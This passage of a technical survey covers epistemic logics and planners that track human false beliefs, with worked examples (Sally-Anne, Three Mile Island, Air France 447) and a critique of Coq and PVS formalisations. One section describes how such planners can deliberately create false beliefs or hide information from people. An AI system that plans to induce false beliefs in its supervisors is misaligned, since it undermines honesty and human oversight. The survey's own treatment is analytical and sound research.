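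The planner decides what to say by trying to correct one fact at a time, then two, and so on until no relevant false belief remains. The robot can tell the human about the salt, or wait to add it until the human is there to see it. Waiting prevents the false belief from forming and needs no conversation, which helps in a noisy room.

Like Pepper's model, this planner can represent true and false beliefs but not uncertainty. *An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions* (Shekhar, Favier and Alami, 2024) removes this restriction. In its model, the human has a rough idea of what the robot might do alone, so the number of worlds the human considers possible grows while they are away and shrinks when they return and look around.

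In their example, a human and a robot sort cubes from two tables into two boxes, and cubes from the same table must share a box. The human comes back from the other table and finds a cube missing. The human can see where it went if the boxes are transparent, but if they are opaque, can infer only that the robot put it in one of them. The robot can explain, wait for a question, or put another cube from the same table into the correct box while the human watches, which reveals where the first one is.

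The Sally-Anne calculation depends on the assumption that Sally suspects nothing. If she thinks Anne might move the marble, her arrows from Move lead to both Move and Nothing, as do her arrows from Nothing. After the update, she considers both Moved and Unmoved possible, so she doesn't know where the marble is but has no false belief about it. Since she misses the same event in both versions, a record of what a person missed is enough to identify which facts they may be wrong about, but establishing a false belief also requires knowing what they assume happens in their absence.

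### When Sally looks in the basket

The standard update has a more serious problem, which appears when a person discovers their mistake. Suppose that Sally comes back and looks in the basket while Anne watches. The event model now contains a single event, Look, whose precondition is that the basket is empty (¬*basket*). Both people know that it is happening, so both have an arrow from Look to itself. The product update gives the following result:

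1. The precondition of Look is true in Moved, so the new model contains a world that pairs Moved with Look.
2. The precondition is false in Unmoved, so Unmoved disappears.
3. Sally's only arrow from Moved led to Unmoved, so she now has no arrows at all.

A person believes whatever is true in every world that their arrows reach. If their arrows reach no worlds, they believe every statement. Sally now believes that the marble is not in the basket, as she should, but she also believes that it is in the basket. This violates axiom D, which rules out contradictory beliefs. *Towards Epistemic-Doxastic Planning with Observation and Revision* (Engesser, Herzig and Perrotin, 2024) describes the general result that a product update can turn a KD45 model into one that no longer satisfies KD45.

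B *p* ∧ ¬*p* is now true of Sally for every false statement *p*, so a system that monitors false beliefs would attribute every possible false belief to her just after she had corrected her only one. Pepper's two checks would also give conflicting results. If Sally asked for a cube, the robot would say nothing, because she "believes" that the cube is where it actually is. If she reached for a box, the robot would tell her about every cube in the other boxes.

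Pepper never reaches this state, because the actions in its model have no preconditions and so never eliminate worlds, but this leads to a different error. Suppose Sally believes the cube is in box 1, returns, and takes it out of box 2. Dissing and Bolander represent such an action by making "the cube is in box 2" false. In the world Sally believes in, that statement was already false, and "the cube is in box 1" remains true. The robot would therefore conclude that she still believes the cube is in box 1 while she is holding it. Dissing and Bolander acknowledge that their models cannot represent recovery from a false belief.

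Buckingham and colleagues' repair concerns who is watching, so it does not solve this problem either. They leave open whether their updates preserve KD45, but the case of Sally looking in the basket shows that the updates do not. Under their rules for sensing, she considers only the event of finding the basket empty, and that event cannot happen in the one world she believes possible.

### Ranking the possibilities

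The usual fix is to keep the possibilities that a person does not believe in, instead of deleting them. A plausibility model does this by ranking possible worlds by how plausible each person finds them. *Adaptation and Communication in Human-Robot Teaming to Handle Discrepancies in Agents' Beliefs* (Zhang and Williams, 2023) explains and extends this kind of model. A person believes whatever is true in all of their most plausible worlds. They believe φ conditionally on ψ if φ is true in the most plausible of the worlds where ψ is true, so the ranking also determines what they would believe if they learned something new.

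Agents rank events by plausibility too. When Anne moves the marble, Sally considers the event Move less plausible than the event Nothing, but does not rule it out. After the update she ranks the world Unmoved above Moved, so she believes that the marble is in the basket. Looking in the basket eliminates Unmoved. Moved is then her most plausible world, so she believes that the marble is not in the basket, and her beliefs remain consistent.

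The difficulty is that someone has to supply the ranking. With only two worlds there is no choice to make, but suppose Anne might have put the marble in the box or in her pocket. When Sally finds the basket empty, her new belief depends on which of these she ranked higher, and nothing she has seen or done determines that ranking.

Defining knowledge as truth in every ranked world misdescribes Sally, because it implies that she believes the marble is in the basket but also believes that she does not know it. The S5 model of Three Mile Island misdescribed a confident crew in the same way.

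Zhang and Williams use plausibility models to represent mistakes in a person's mental model of how a task works. In their example, a robot fetches a mug or a glass while a human chooses coffee or juice. Coffee must go in the mug and juice in the glass, but the human thinks any combination will do. The robot can explain the rule, or wait for the human to choose a drink and then bring the right container. Tracking what the human has seen would not reveal this mistake, so the plausibility model must already include it. Zhang and Williams include it by putting a different set of rules in each possible world.

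### Keeping a record for each fact

Engesser and colleagues avoid the problem by replacing the worlds with a record of two things about each person and each fact: whether the person has a true belief about it, and whether they have a "mere" belief, meaning a belief that is not knowledge. They assume that all knowledge comes from observation, so a belief becomes a mere belief when the person stops looking. The Sally-Anne task then requires only a few changes to the record:

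| Event | True belief? | Mere belief? | Sally's state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sally watches the marble in the basket | Yes | No | Observation |
| Sally leaves | Yes | Yes | Lucky belief |
| Anne moves the marble | No | Yes | False belief |
| Sally sees that it has moved | Yes | No | Observation |

In the fourth state, both answers are "no" and the person has no belief about the fact. If a fact changes while the person is not observing it, a lucky belief becomes false and a false belief becomes lucky. When the person looks again, the record returns to "observation", whatever it was before. Because this method does not use possible worlds, it avoids the problem of Sally having none left.

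Because the method is so simple, it cannot represent beliefs nested more deeply than beliefs about beliefs. It also implies that anyone who sees that another person is not watching a fact knows whether that person's belief about it is true, false or absent. Engesser and colleagues consider this implication too strong. If the machine were one of the people in such a model, it would learn what an operator believes about a dial's reading just by seeing the operator turn away.

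A more serious problem for supervisors is that the logic uses S5 for knowledge, so by Voorbraak's result, anyone who believes they know something does know it. Engesser and colleagues accept this because they assume observation is reliable. Nobody in their model can wrongly think they are observing a fact, the way the operators at Three Mile Island did with the relief valve.

### What a revision should achieve

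Thielscher and Son (2026), in *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)*, write that there is still no established theory of how to revise a Kripke model when an action exposes a false belief. They approach the problem through postulates, which are conditions that any reasonable method should meet. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson proposed the original set in 1985 for a single reasoner, and Thielscher and Son adapt it to several. Three of the adapted postulates are especially relevant here:

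- Success: after learning something, a person believes it.
- Consistency: learning something that is not self-contradictory does not leave anyone with contradictory beliefs, unless they already had them.
- Subexpansion: suppose a person learns one thing, and a second thing is compatible with their new beliefs. Learning both at once must then give them at least the beliefs they would have if they simply added the second.

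The standard update meets Success when Sally looks in the basket, but only because she believes everything, and it violates Consistency.

Full-meet revision, one of three methods Thielscher and Son present, satisfies all the adapted 1985 postulates but is drastic. If Sally finds the basket empty, everyone loses all their other beliefs about the world, so Anne no longer has any idea where she put the marble.

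The other two methods rewrite Sally's worlds without changing Anne's beliefs about the marble. If Sally's only world has the marble in the basket, they change that world just enough to make the basket empty. One method always rewrites the worlds. The other rewrites them only when the new information contradicts the person's beliefs, and otherwise deletes the worlds that do not fit.

Thielscher and Son state that both rewriting methods satisfy Subexpansion, but an example contradicts this. Suppose Sally is certain that the marble is not in the box, and believes that the box holds either both a ball and a bell or neither. If she learns that the marble is in the box and then adds that the ball is there, she can conclude that the bell is there too. If she learns about the marble and the ball at once, both methods rewrite her "neither" world as one with a marble and a ball but no bell, so she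 no longer concludes that the bell is there.

A modeller can prevent this by entering the link between the ball and the bell as a permanent rule that the rewriting must satisfy. For a monitored operator, the modeller might link a hot drain pipe to an open valve, or the combination of two warning messages to a false airspeed. Without these rules, the monitor may misjudge what the operator will conclude from a new reading.

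### Seeing without believing

All these systems make assumptions about how seeing leads to believing. The planner for the pasta task assumes that a person who enters a room notices every observable fact there. A monitor that used this rule at Three Mile Island would have recorded that the operators had noticed the two lamps for the emergency feedwater valves, which they missed. Tracking where people look is an improvement, but Shvo and colleagues' version only estimates which quarter of the room a person is facing.

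Event models can also represent a person seeing one event and mistaking it for another. The model for Three Mile Island has two events. In Shuts, the signal to close the relief valve goes out and the valve closes. In Sticks, the signal goes out but the valve stays open. Sticks actually happened, but the operators took it for Shuts, so their arrow from Sticks leads to Shuts. If we start from one world where the valve is open and no signal has gone out, the product update produces the worlds Stuck and Shut, with the same belief arrows for the operators as in the earlier model.

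The crew were in the control room the whole time, so a record of who was present would not have revealed the mistake. A computer could have drawn the arrow from Sticks to Shuts only if it had information about how the operators interpreted the lamp.

Memory is another weak point. Engesser and colleagues assume that people don't forget, which they call a strong assumption because beliefs about unobserved things usually weaken with time. They suggest adding a deadline after which a belief turns into ignorance. Without one, if an operator checked a valve at the start of a long shift, a monitor would still treat the operator as certain of its position hours later.

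Absent people also learn things in ways that the machine does not detect. An operator may get a phone call from a colleague, read the log on returning, or work out what happened, like the human who finds a cube missing. A monitor will report false beliefs that people do not hold if it treats those who are absent as having learned nothing, and it will miss real ones if it treats those who are present as having noticed everything.

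### Planning to create a false belief

A planner that can find actions to correct a false belief can also find actions to cause one, because it searches for a sequence of actions that makes a given goal true, and that goal can be "Sally believes that the marble is in the basket, and it is not". Engesser and colleagues give the example of a plan that produces a false belief in one person while keeping another person's beliefs correct. For Sally and Anne, the plan is to wait until Sally leaves and then move the marble while Anne watches.

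Techniques for helping people can also be used to hide things from them. The planner for the pasta task can delay an action until the human is present to see it, and a planner with a different goal could delay the action until the human had left. In a scenario from Shvo and colleagues, one person wants to tell another about a third person's birthday party, which is a secret, without knowing that the third person is listening just outside the door. The robot closes the door. This protects the secret by controlling what someone can hear, but it leaves the speaker's false belief about who is nearby uncorrected.

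A goal that seems harmless can have bad solutions. Shvo and colleagues first asked their planner to remove any disagreement between the robot and the human about whether the human's plans would work. In the kitchen, the robot could do this by telling Alice that the bowl was not in the first cabinet and then moving it to a third place, so that looking in either the first or second cabinet would fail. Alice and the robot would agree, but Alice would still have no bowl. The researchers then added the requirement that at least one plan must work and that Alice must believe it will.

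A designer could likewise forbid any step that gives the supervisor a false belief. A strict version of this rule would make the robot in the pasta task report every counter it wiped, or wait to wipe until the human was watching. Favier and colleagues avoid this by ignoring false beliefs that would not affect the human's next actions. But their test covers only the shared task, so a supervisor could remain mistaken about anything the planner's designers had left out of that task.

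## Checking the reasoning in proof assistants

Handwritten proofs about these logics sometimes contain mistakes. Ahrenbach's soundness proof for DASL relies on a condition that does not guarantee the axiom PR, and Thielscher and Son's claim that both their rewriting methods satisfy Subexpansion has a counterexample. A proof assistant would not have accepted a proof of either statement, because it checks that every step follows from the definitions and axioms the user entered. Ahrenbach used the proof assistant Coq (now called Rocq) to check parts of DASL, and Alves and colleagues used PVS to check ASL.

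### Formulas as data and formulas as functions

A proof assistant's built-in logic normally lacks the operators K and B, but a modeller can add them through a deep or shallow embedding.

A deep embedding treats formulas as data. Ahrenbach's code lists the ways to build a formula, one of which combines a person and a formula into a new formula. "The operator knows that the valve is closed" becomes `K Operator closed`, a tree with `K` at the top and `Operator` and `closed` below it. The tree has no meaning until the modeller specifies which formulas are provable, or at which worlds they are true. Proofs can be data too, each built from a fixed list of axioms and rules.

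A shallow embedding turns each formula into a function from worlds to truth values. In the valve model, *closed* is the function that returns false at Stuck and true at Shut. K is then an operation on such functions:

K(*p*)(*w*) = for every world *v*, if a knowledge arrow runs from *w* to *v*, then *p*(*v*)

Knowledge arrows run from Stuck to both worlds, so K(*closed*)(Stuck) is true only if *closed* is true at both. But *closed* is false at Stuck, so K(*closed*)(Stuck) is false. B works the same way, but with belief arrows.

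Rushby (2017), in *PVS Embeddings of Propositional and Quantified Modal Logic*, built both shallow and deep embeddings in PVS and found that they worked about equally well for simple arguments. He recommends a deep embedding for proving results about a logic rather than within it. Fagin and Halpern's notion of awareness also needs a deep embedding. A trainee who has heard of the signal but never of the relief valve is aware of *sent* ∨ ¬*sent* but not of *closed* ∨ ¬*closed*. Both formulas are true at every world, so a shallow embedding represents them as the same function, and no operator on functions can treat them differently.

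Modellers can also combine deep and shallow embeddings. *Faithful Logic Embeddings in HOL* (Benzmüller, 2025) put one deep and two shallow embeddings of modal logic into the proof assistant Isabelle, whose automated tools proved that the three agree. *First-Order Modal Logic in HOL* (Benzmüller and Kirchner, 2026) extended the method to formulas that quantify over individuals, such as "every gauge is working". A user can then prove something in a shallow embedding, where automation works best, and transfer the result to the deep one.

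### DASL in Coq

Ahrenbach's deep embedding first models the cockpit, with three agents (pilot, copilot and autopilot), three control laws and twelve control inputs. The code divides instrument readings into 27 categories. In one example, `VertUp1` stands for a nose-up reading between 0° and 10° and `VertUp2` for one between 11° and 20°. With those bands, the code would register the change when the pilot flying Air France 447 reduced the pitch from more than 10° to about 6°, but would miss a reduction from 9° to 1°. A safety precondition that depends on a particular speed or angle therefore needs a band that starts or ends at that value.

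The code then defines which formulas are theorems, using what Coq calls an inductive type. A formula is a theorem only if the listed axioms and rules can produce it. The printed list has fourteen entries:

- three axioms of ordinary propositional logic
- modus ponens, the rule that *p* and *p* → *q* together give *q*
- necessitation for K and for B
- eight axioms about knowledge and belief

Ahrenbach defines the axioms about actions separately. DASL has three axioms linking knowledge and belief, but the printed list omits one of them, B *p* → K B *p*, which the paper's text includes.

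The theorem about Air France 447 has two premises, the aircraft's configuration and the pilot's hard nose-up command. The conclusion is that the pilot has unrecognised ignorance of the safety precondition *p*, written ¬K *p* ∧ ¬K ¬K *p*. Ahrenbach also proved a general version for any action whose safety precondition is false.

Neither version needs the missing axiom, because the derivation from an unsafe input never uses it. The axiom does matter for Ahrenbach's safety property SNI, which requires that whenever *p* is false, the pilot knows that they do not know *p*. In the full logic, SNI fails exactly when the pilot falsely believes *p*. With only the printed axioms, it can also fail when the pilot is right. Consider a model with three worlds, where *p* is false in Actual and Imagined and true in Other. The pilot's belief arrows lead from Actual and Imagined to Imagined, and from Other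 to itself. Knowledge arrows lead from Actual to all three worlds, and from each of the others only to itself. In Actual, the pilot correctly believes that *p* is false. But because K *p* is true in Other, the pilot does not know that they do not know *p*, so a cockpit designed to maintain SNI would have to correct a pilot who had made no mistake.

Ahrenbach sensibly states the instrument readings as a premise of the theorem rather than as an axiom. Under the necessitation rule, the pilot knows every axiom, so if the readings were an axiom, the pilot would have known about the alternate law and the airspeeds all along.

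The Air France theorem also needs a fact missing from the printed list, that the aircraft cannot be in normal law and alternate law at the same time. `Normal` and `Alternate2` are different values in Coq, but "the aircraft is in normal law" and "the aircraft is in alternate law" are unrelated formulas, and none of the fourteen entries prevents both from being true. Without the added fact, the readings do not imply that the safety precondition is false. The general version does not need it because it takes as a premise that the precondition is false.

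### Facts added without proof

Ahrenbach adds many standard facts of propositional logic to Coq as axioms instead of proving them. One of them, `simplifyL`, states that if *p* ∧ *q* is a theorem, then so is *p*. Others cover contraposition and chains of implications. These facts are correct, and with the usual definition of "and", the propositional axioms and modus ponens are enough to prove them. But Coq does not check axioms, so an error in one could go undetected.

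Such an error can look harmless. Necessitation says that if *p* is a theorem, then K *p* is a theorem. This is very different from *p* → K *p*, which means that the pilot knows everything that is true. Rushby points out that modal logic does not generally allow the step from "if *p* is a theorem, then *q* is a theorem" to "*p* → *q* is a theorem". Suppose a user mistakenly added an axiom that allowed it:

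1. Necessitation and the new axiom make *p* → K *p* a theorem for every *p*.
2. Applied to ¬*p*, this gives ¬*p* → K ¬*p*.
3. People believe what they know, so ¬*p* → B ¬*p*.
4. Axiom D forbids contradictory beliefs, so ¬*p* → ¬B *p*.

Nobody could then have a false belief, and Coq would certify the proof.

The same step explains why K cannot be an operator on Coq's own propositions with necessitation as a rule. In Coq, anyone who can prove *q* after assuming *p* has proved *p* → *q*, so the rule would again give *p* → K *p*. Ahrenbach, citing earlier work by Pierre Lescanne, writes that Coq cannot represent modal logic directly. Both kinds of embedding solve this by keeping modal formulas separate from Coq's propositions. *Agent-Based Logics in Dependent Type Theory* (Baston 2024) uses a shallow embedding in a system closely related to Coq's, representing epistemic formulas as predicates.

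The printed code defines provability but not possible worlds, so it does not check Ahrenbach's soundness proof, where the faulty condition for PR occurs.

### ASL in PVS

The PVS version of ASL is a shallow embedding with one accessibility relation for knowledge and another for belief. Its main example is the Air India 855 accident. Alves and colleagues state the facts of the accident at one world, `here`, where the captain banks left and the attitude indicators do not all show a right bank. Ahrenbach and Goodloe had described formulas such as B K *p* as valid, meaning true in every world, when they were true only in the actual world. Alves and colleagues report that this "diverted our PVS investigations for some time".

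Making the same mistake about the instruments would have made the accident impossible in the model. If the indicators disagreed in every world, the captain would have believed that they disagreed, and by axiom D could not also have believed that they agreed. One practical benefit of a proof assistant is that it requires users to specify where each statement is true.

PVS can also list everything on which a proof depends. For the theorem that the captain lacked negative introspection, the list contains the facts of the accident, ASL's axiom about actions and four of its axioms about knowledge and belief:

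| Axiom | ASL in PVS | DASL as described | DASL's printed Coq list | Used in the PVS proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K *p* → *p* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| K *p* → K K *p* | Yes | No | No | No |
| B *p* → ¬B ¬*p* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B *p* → B B *p* | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| ¬B *p* → B ¬B *p* | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| K *p* → B *p* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B *p* → B K *p* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
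| B *p* → K B *p* | No | Yes | No | No |

The list narrows any dispute about the result to the assumptions the proof uses. A reader can accept the proof while doubting that people always know what they know, because it does not use K *p* → K K *p*, but they must accept B *p* → B K *p*, which it does use.

Proving that the captain held a false belief does not even need an axiom about knowledge. ASL's axiom about actions implies that the captain believed the condition, and the facts of the accident make the condition false.

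### An axiom that contradicts axiom D

In the PVS code, the axiom about actions is `Q => B(S(P,Q))`. Q represents the action and P the condition that makes it safe. S(P,Q) is true at a world if P is true there and a "safety" arrow leads from that world to one where Q is true. Alves and colleagues call the intended reading "rather contentious", because nothing identifies Q as an action and the axiom could concern any two propositions.

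That is in fact how PVS treats it. As Rushby explains, PVS automatically applies a formula to every value of its free variables, so the axiom covers all P and all Q. Read this way, it is inconsistent with axiom D:

1. Let Q be true at every world and P false at every world. Both are functions from worlds to truth values, so both are formulas.
2. Q is true, so the axiom gives B(S(P,Q)).
3. S(P,Q) requires P, so it is false at every world.
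4. The pilot therefore believes something that is false at every world. This is possible only if no belief arrow leaves the pilot's world, since an arrow would have to lead to a world where S(P,Q) was true.
5. Axiom D requires at least one belief arrow to leave every world. The code declares that at least one world exists, so this is a contradiction.

Anything follows from a contradiction, so PVS could use these axioms to prove both that the captain of Air India 855 had a false belief and that the captain had none.

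The contradiction shows that no situation satisfies the axioms. This is a stronger objection than the Christmas Day one, which shows that they permit irrelevant diagnoses.

The proof about Air India 855 does not depend on the contradiction. It applies the axiom to only one pair, where P is "all the indicators show a right bank" and Q is the left bank. The proof still works if we replace the general axiom with this single case, and a two-world model shows that the axioms are then consistent. The captain banks left in both worlds. P is false in the actual world and true in the other, which is the only world the captain believes possible. The knowledge and belief arrows match those in the valve model, except that the knowledge arrow from Shut back to Stuck has no counterpart. The second world also has a safety arrow to itself.

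Restricting Q to actions would not be enough to fix the problem. *Formalizing a Many-Sorted Hybrid Polyadic Modal Logic in Lean* (Oltean, Macovei and Leustean, 2026) describes a framework in which every formula has a declared sort, and the proof assistant Lean rejects formulas that mix sorts incorrectly. A modeller could use it to separate actions from conditions, so that nobody could enter "today is Christmas Day" as an action. But if P could still be any condition, it could be false at every world. Anyone who performed any action would then have contradictory beliefs, so in the logic nobody could ever act.

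DASL avoids the contradiction by tying each action to its own safety precondition. The user can no longer choose P separately from Q, so step 1 of the derivation is available only if someone has listed an impossible precondition.

### Premises that cannot all be true

The model of Air France 447 has nearly the same problem, because it makes the nose-up input possible only in alternate law and safe only in normal law. Under the original PR and axiom D, no pilot can make that input, so the premises of the Air France theorem cannot all be true.

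The theorem is then correct only because contradictory premises imply everything. The same premises would also imply that the pilot had perfect negative introspection. A proof assistant accepts such theorems because the reasoning is valid.

To detect these problems, a user can look for a model in which all the axioms and premises are true. Isabelle's Nitpick tool searches for models automatically, usually to find counterexamples. It would be well suited to testing Ahrenbach's soundness claim for PR, which fails in a model with a single world. If a search finds no model of the axioms, that is a good reason to examine them, though it does not prove that they are inconsistent.

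*Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4* (2026) translates a set of modal arguments from Isabelle into Lean, which has no model finder. Where Nitpick, Isabelle's model finder, had found a counterexample, the Lean version can only check that the statement is well formed and leave it unproved.

### Other mechanised epistemic logics

Ahrenbach's Coq code builds on earlier work, including Lescanne's mechanised logic of common knowledge, published in 2006. Something is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In 2010 and 2011 Marko Maliković and Mirko Čubrilo used Coq and dynamic epistemic logic to analyse Cluedo, a board game in which players work out which cards are hidden. Ahrenbach adopted their way of defining formulas and theorems. The code also has two operators for groups of agents, apparently for common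 knowledge and common belief, but they appear in none of the fourteen entries, so the code has no special rules for reasoning with them.

Much of the other work proves that a logic is complete, meaning that its axioms can prove every formula that is true in all the intended models. This complements soundness, and the usual proof, named after the logician Leon Henkin, goes as follows:

1. Take a formula that the axioms cannot prove. Its negation is then consistent with them.
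2. Extend the negation to a set of formulas that is consistent and as large as possible.
3. Treat all such sets as possible worlds. Draw a knowledge arrow from one set to another if the second contains everything that the first says the person knows.
4. Show that a formula is true at a world exactly when it belongs to that set. The unprovable formula is therefore false somewhere.

The completeness argument concerns every formula of the logic, so a deep embedding suits it. Bruno Bentzen used Lean to check the argument for S5 in *A Henkin-style completeness proof for the modal logic S5* (2019). *Formalization of PAL·S5 in Proof Assistant* (2020) covers several agents and adds public announcements, which are true statements that everyone hears. Announcing *p* deletes the worlds where *p* is false. The formalization includes a theorem that reduces what agents will know after an announcement to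 what they know before it. For a plain fact *q*, "after *p* is announced, an agent knows *q*" is equivalent to *p* → K(*p* → *q*).

In S5, a person always considers the actual world possible, and a true announcement cannot delete that world, so the person always keeps at least one arrow. Sally lost all her arrows when she looked in the basket because she had not considered the actual world possible. The checked results about announcements therefore cover only people who have no false beliefs.

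For supervisors, the most useful completeness proof is probably *Stalnaker's Epistemic Logic in Isabelle/HOL* (2024). It extends Asta Halkjær From's general Isabelle proof for modal logics to S4.2, the logic of knowledge in Stalnaker's theory. S4.2 adds one axiom to S4: ¬K ¬K *p* → K ¬K ¬*p*. Since B *p* is equivalent to ¬K ¬K *p* in that theory, the axiom means that anyone who believes *p* knows that they do not know *p* to be false. S4.2 allows for false belief, since an operator who wrongly believes that the relief valve is closed still satisfies the axiom. They are certain that they do not know the valve to be open.

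Other projects cover more logics. According to *Verified completeness in Henkin-style for intuitionistic propositional logic* (2023), Hagemeier and Kirst proved completeness for an epistemic logic based on intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that every statement is either true or false. *Library-Grade Modal Logic* (2026) cites a Lean completeness proof for coalition logic with common knowledge, which concerns what groups can bring about. The framework by Oltean and colleagues has a checked soundness proof and includes an epistemic logic for reasoning about what each party in a security protocol can infer from the messages it receives.

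### What a checked proof guarantees

AI systems now write some of these proofs. In *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, Saitou and Noguchi (2026) report that the first complete Lean versions of their three main results, from 2024 and 2025, contained no AI-generated code. They used AI assistance for some of their proofs in modal logic and provability logic, a modal logic whose operator means "it is provable that". Lean checks AI-assisted proofs the same way it checks any others. It also lets users write `sorry` in place of a missing proof. Saitou and Noguchi's main results contain no `sorry`, but the two authors identify a few other statements that still do.

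An AI prover makes it more important to examine the axioms. If asked about Air India 855, it could use the contradiction in ASL's axioms, as PVS interprets them, to derive the desired conclusion in a few steps without any facts about the flight, and PVS would accept the proof. The list of dependencies would reveal the problem, because it would include the axiom about actions and axiom D but not the facts of the accident. Those facts do appear in the list for Alves and colleagues' own proof.

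A checked proof guarantees that the conclusion follows from the axioms and definitions. Determining whether those axioms and definitions describe a person requires evidence about people. If the pilot flying Air France 447 pulled back out of surprise, without any belief about stall protection, PR was false of him at that moment, but Coq would still accept every step of the proof.

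## What these logics cannot express or compute

Most of the logics described so far share axiom K and necessitation, which together imply that people believe every consequence of what they believe. This property, called logical omniscience, is false of everybody, whereas PR is false of some pilots some of the time. Anyone building a monitor on these logics also faces three other limits, which concern degrees of belief, beliefs about particular objects, and the amount of computation required.

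### Believing every consequence

*Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) credits Hintikka's 1962 book with first identifying the problem. The proof is short. Suppose that a person believes *p* and *r*, and that *q* follows from them:

1. Because *q* follows from *p* and *r*, *p* → (*r* → *q*) is a logical truth.
2. Necessitation gives B(*p* → (*r* → *q*)).
3. The person believes *p*, so axiom K gives B(*r* → *q*).
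4. The person believes *r*, so axiom K gives B *q*.

Redrawing the arrows does not help, because the person's belief arrows lead only to worlds where *p* and *r* are both true, and *q* is true in all of those.

Suppose a monitor at Three Mile Island had used KD45 to model the operators, and the operators had learned two rules in training. Water in the sump means there is a leak (*water* → *leak*), and a leak means the relief valve is not closed (*leak* → ¬*closed*). Before 4:11 the monitor correctly attributes B(*closed*) to them. Then the sump alarm sounds, and the monitor adds B(*water*). Axiom K now gives B(*leak*) and B(¬*closed*), and axiom D rules out B(*closed*). The monitor withdraws its diagnosis and gives no warning, although nobody had connected the alarm with the valve. The operators did not shut the backup valve for another two hours and eleven minutes.

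The same thing can happen after a warning. Thielscher and Son require a person's revised beliefs to include all their logical consequences, as the classical postulates do. A monitor that followed this rule might tell the operators that the valve was open, then assume they had worked out that the rising water level was misleading and that the emergency pumps should be running.

According to *Ignorance with(out) Grasping*, a repair must balance how much it idealises the reasoner against how much reasoning ability it leaves them. Awareness logic is one such repair and works by filtering out statements that the person does not have in mind, while three others work differently.

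In 1975 Hintikka defended the use of impossible worlds, where the laws of logic can fail, so the modeller stipulates which statements are true. The operators' belief arrow could lead to a world where *water*, *closed* and both rules are true but *leak* is false. The operators would then believe the premises but not the conclusion, which matches what happened. But the modeller could just as easily stipulate a world where "the pipe is hot and the sump is filling" is true and "the sump is filling" is false. Impossible worlds can therefore represent a failure to draw a conclusion, but a monitor can't use them to predict one.

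Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi proposed algorithmic knowledge in 1994. Each person has an algorithm that takes a statement and returns "yes", "no" or "don't know". The person counts as knowing the statement if the result is "yes". An operator's algorithm might be to look for an emergency procedure that matches the alarm. If no procedure connects the sump alarm with the relief valve, the algorithm returns "don't know" for "the valve is open". An engineer can study and time a process like this, but first has to find out which process the operator uses.

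Step-limited reasoning restricts how many inferences an agent is assumed to make. For example, Moses and Shamo's bounded knowledge applies each of the operator's rules only once. In the sump case, *leak* takes one step and ¬*closed* takes two. A monitor with a limit of one step would attribute B(*leak*) to the operators and keep its correct diagnosis of B(*closed*). With a limit of two, it would make the same mistake as KD45. The actual crew did not make even the one-step inference, and the right limit probably varies with workload.

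Step-limited reasoning is probably the best of these for a monitor, because it needs only a list of rules and a number, and errors in that number have predictable effects. If the limit is too low, the monitor tells people things they have already worked out, and if it is too high, the monitor stays silent when they need help. A designer who considers silence the worse error can set the limit to zero for conclusions that matter to safety, so that the monitor states them.

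Observation also takes effort. *Knowledge on a Budget* (Majer, Manoorkar and colleagues, 2026) labels each piece of evidence with the budgets of time, memory or energy that are enough to obtain it. Its logics can distinguish what a person could observe in principle from what they can observe with the resources they have. This distinction would apply to an operator who could learn a valve's position by sending someone to look but has nobody to send. The budgets don't include the resources needed to reason about the evidence.

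### Sixty per cent sure

KD45 treats belief as certainty, so ¬B(*closed*) is true of an operator who is 60% sure that the relief valve is closed, of one who is 99% sure, and of one who is certain that it is open. If we instead counted any probability above one half as belief, B(*closed*) would be true at 60%, 99% and 100%, and beliefs would no longer combine as KD45 requires, as the example of the 20 gauges showed.

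This matters because people with different degrees of confidence should act differently. Suppose that leaving the backup valve open while the relief valve is stuck costs *L*, and that closing the backup valve costs *c* whether or not the relief valve is stuck. An operator who is 60% sure that the relief valve is closed has reason to close the backup valve if 0.4*L* is greater than *c*, or *L* is more than 2.5 times *c*. For an operator who is 99% sure, *L* must be more than 100 times *c*. If *L* is 20 times *c*, the first operator should act without a warning, while the second needs one. A monitor that warns only when an operator is certain warns neither, and a monitor with a threshold of one half warns both.

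Probabilistic epistemic logic, which Fagin and Halpern developed in the late 1980s and early 1990s, gives each person a probability for each world, and its formulas compare probabilities with numbers. Pₒ stands for the operator's probabilities and Pₘ for the machine's. If the operator gives Shut a probability of 0.6 and Stuck 0.4, then Pₒ(*closed*) = 0.6 is true. The formula Pₘ(Pₒ(*closed*) ≥ 0.9) ≥ 0.8 means that the machine is at least 80% sure that the operator is at least 90% sure that the valve is closed. This formula keeps the operator's doubts about the valve separate from the machine's doubts about the operator.

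To predict how evidence will change these numbers, the model also needs to include how likely the person thinks the evidence is in each world. Suppose the operator thinks the drain pipe has a 90% chance of being hot if the valve is stuck and a 30% chance if it is closed. If they see a hot pipe, they should lower their probability for *closed* from 60% to 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.36), or 33%. An operator who attributes the heat to the valve's earlier opening, as Zewe did, might think a hot pipe equally likely either way, and would stay at 60%. A monitor would therefore need to know which of these mental models the operator had.

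Probabilities do not remove logical omniscience. Every logical truth has a probability of 1, and a conclusion is always at least as probable as the combined premises it follows from. They also conceal how much evidence a person has. Subjective logic, a method for reasoning with uncertain opinions, addresses this by splitting an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With *r* observations in favour and *s* against, the usual formulas are:

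- belief = *r* ÷ (*r* + *s* + 2)
- disbelief = *s* ÷ (*r* + *s* + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 ÷ (*r* + *s* + 2)

If the statement was as likely as not before any evidence arrived, its probability is the belief plus half the uncertainty. Two operators can both be 60% sure for very different reasons:

| Observations | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 for, 1 against | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
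| 59 for, 39 against | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.02 | 0.60 |

The next reading should change the first operator's mind much more than the second's.

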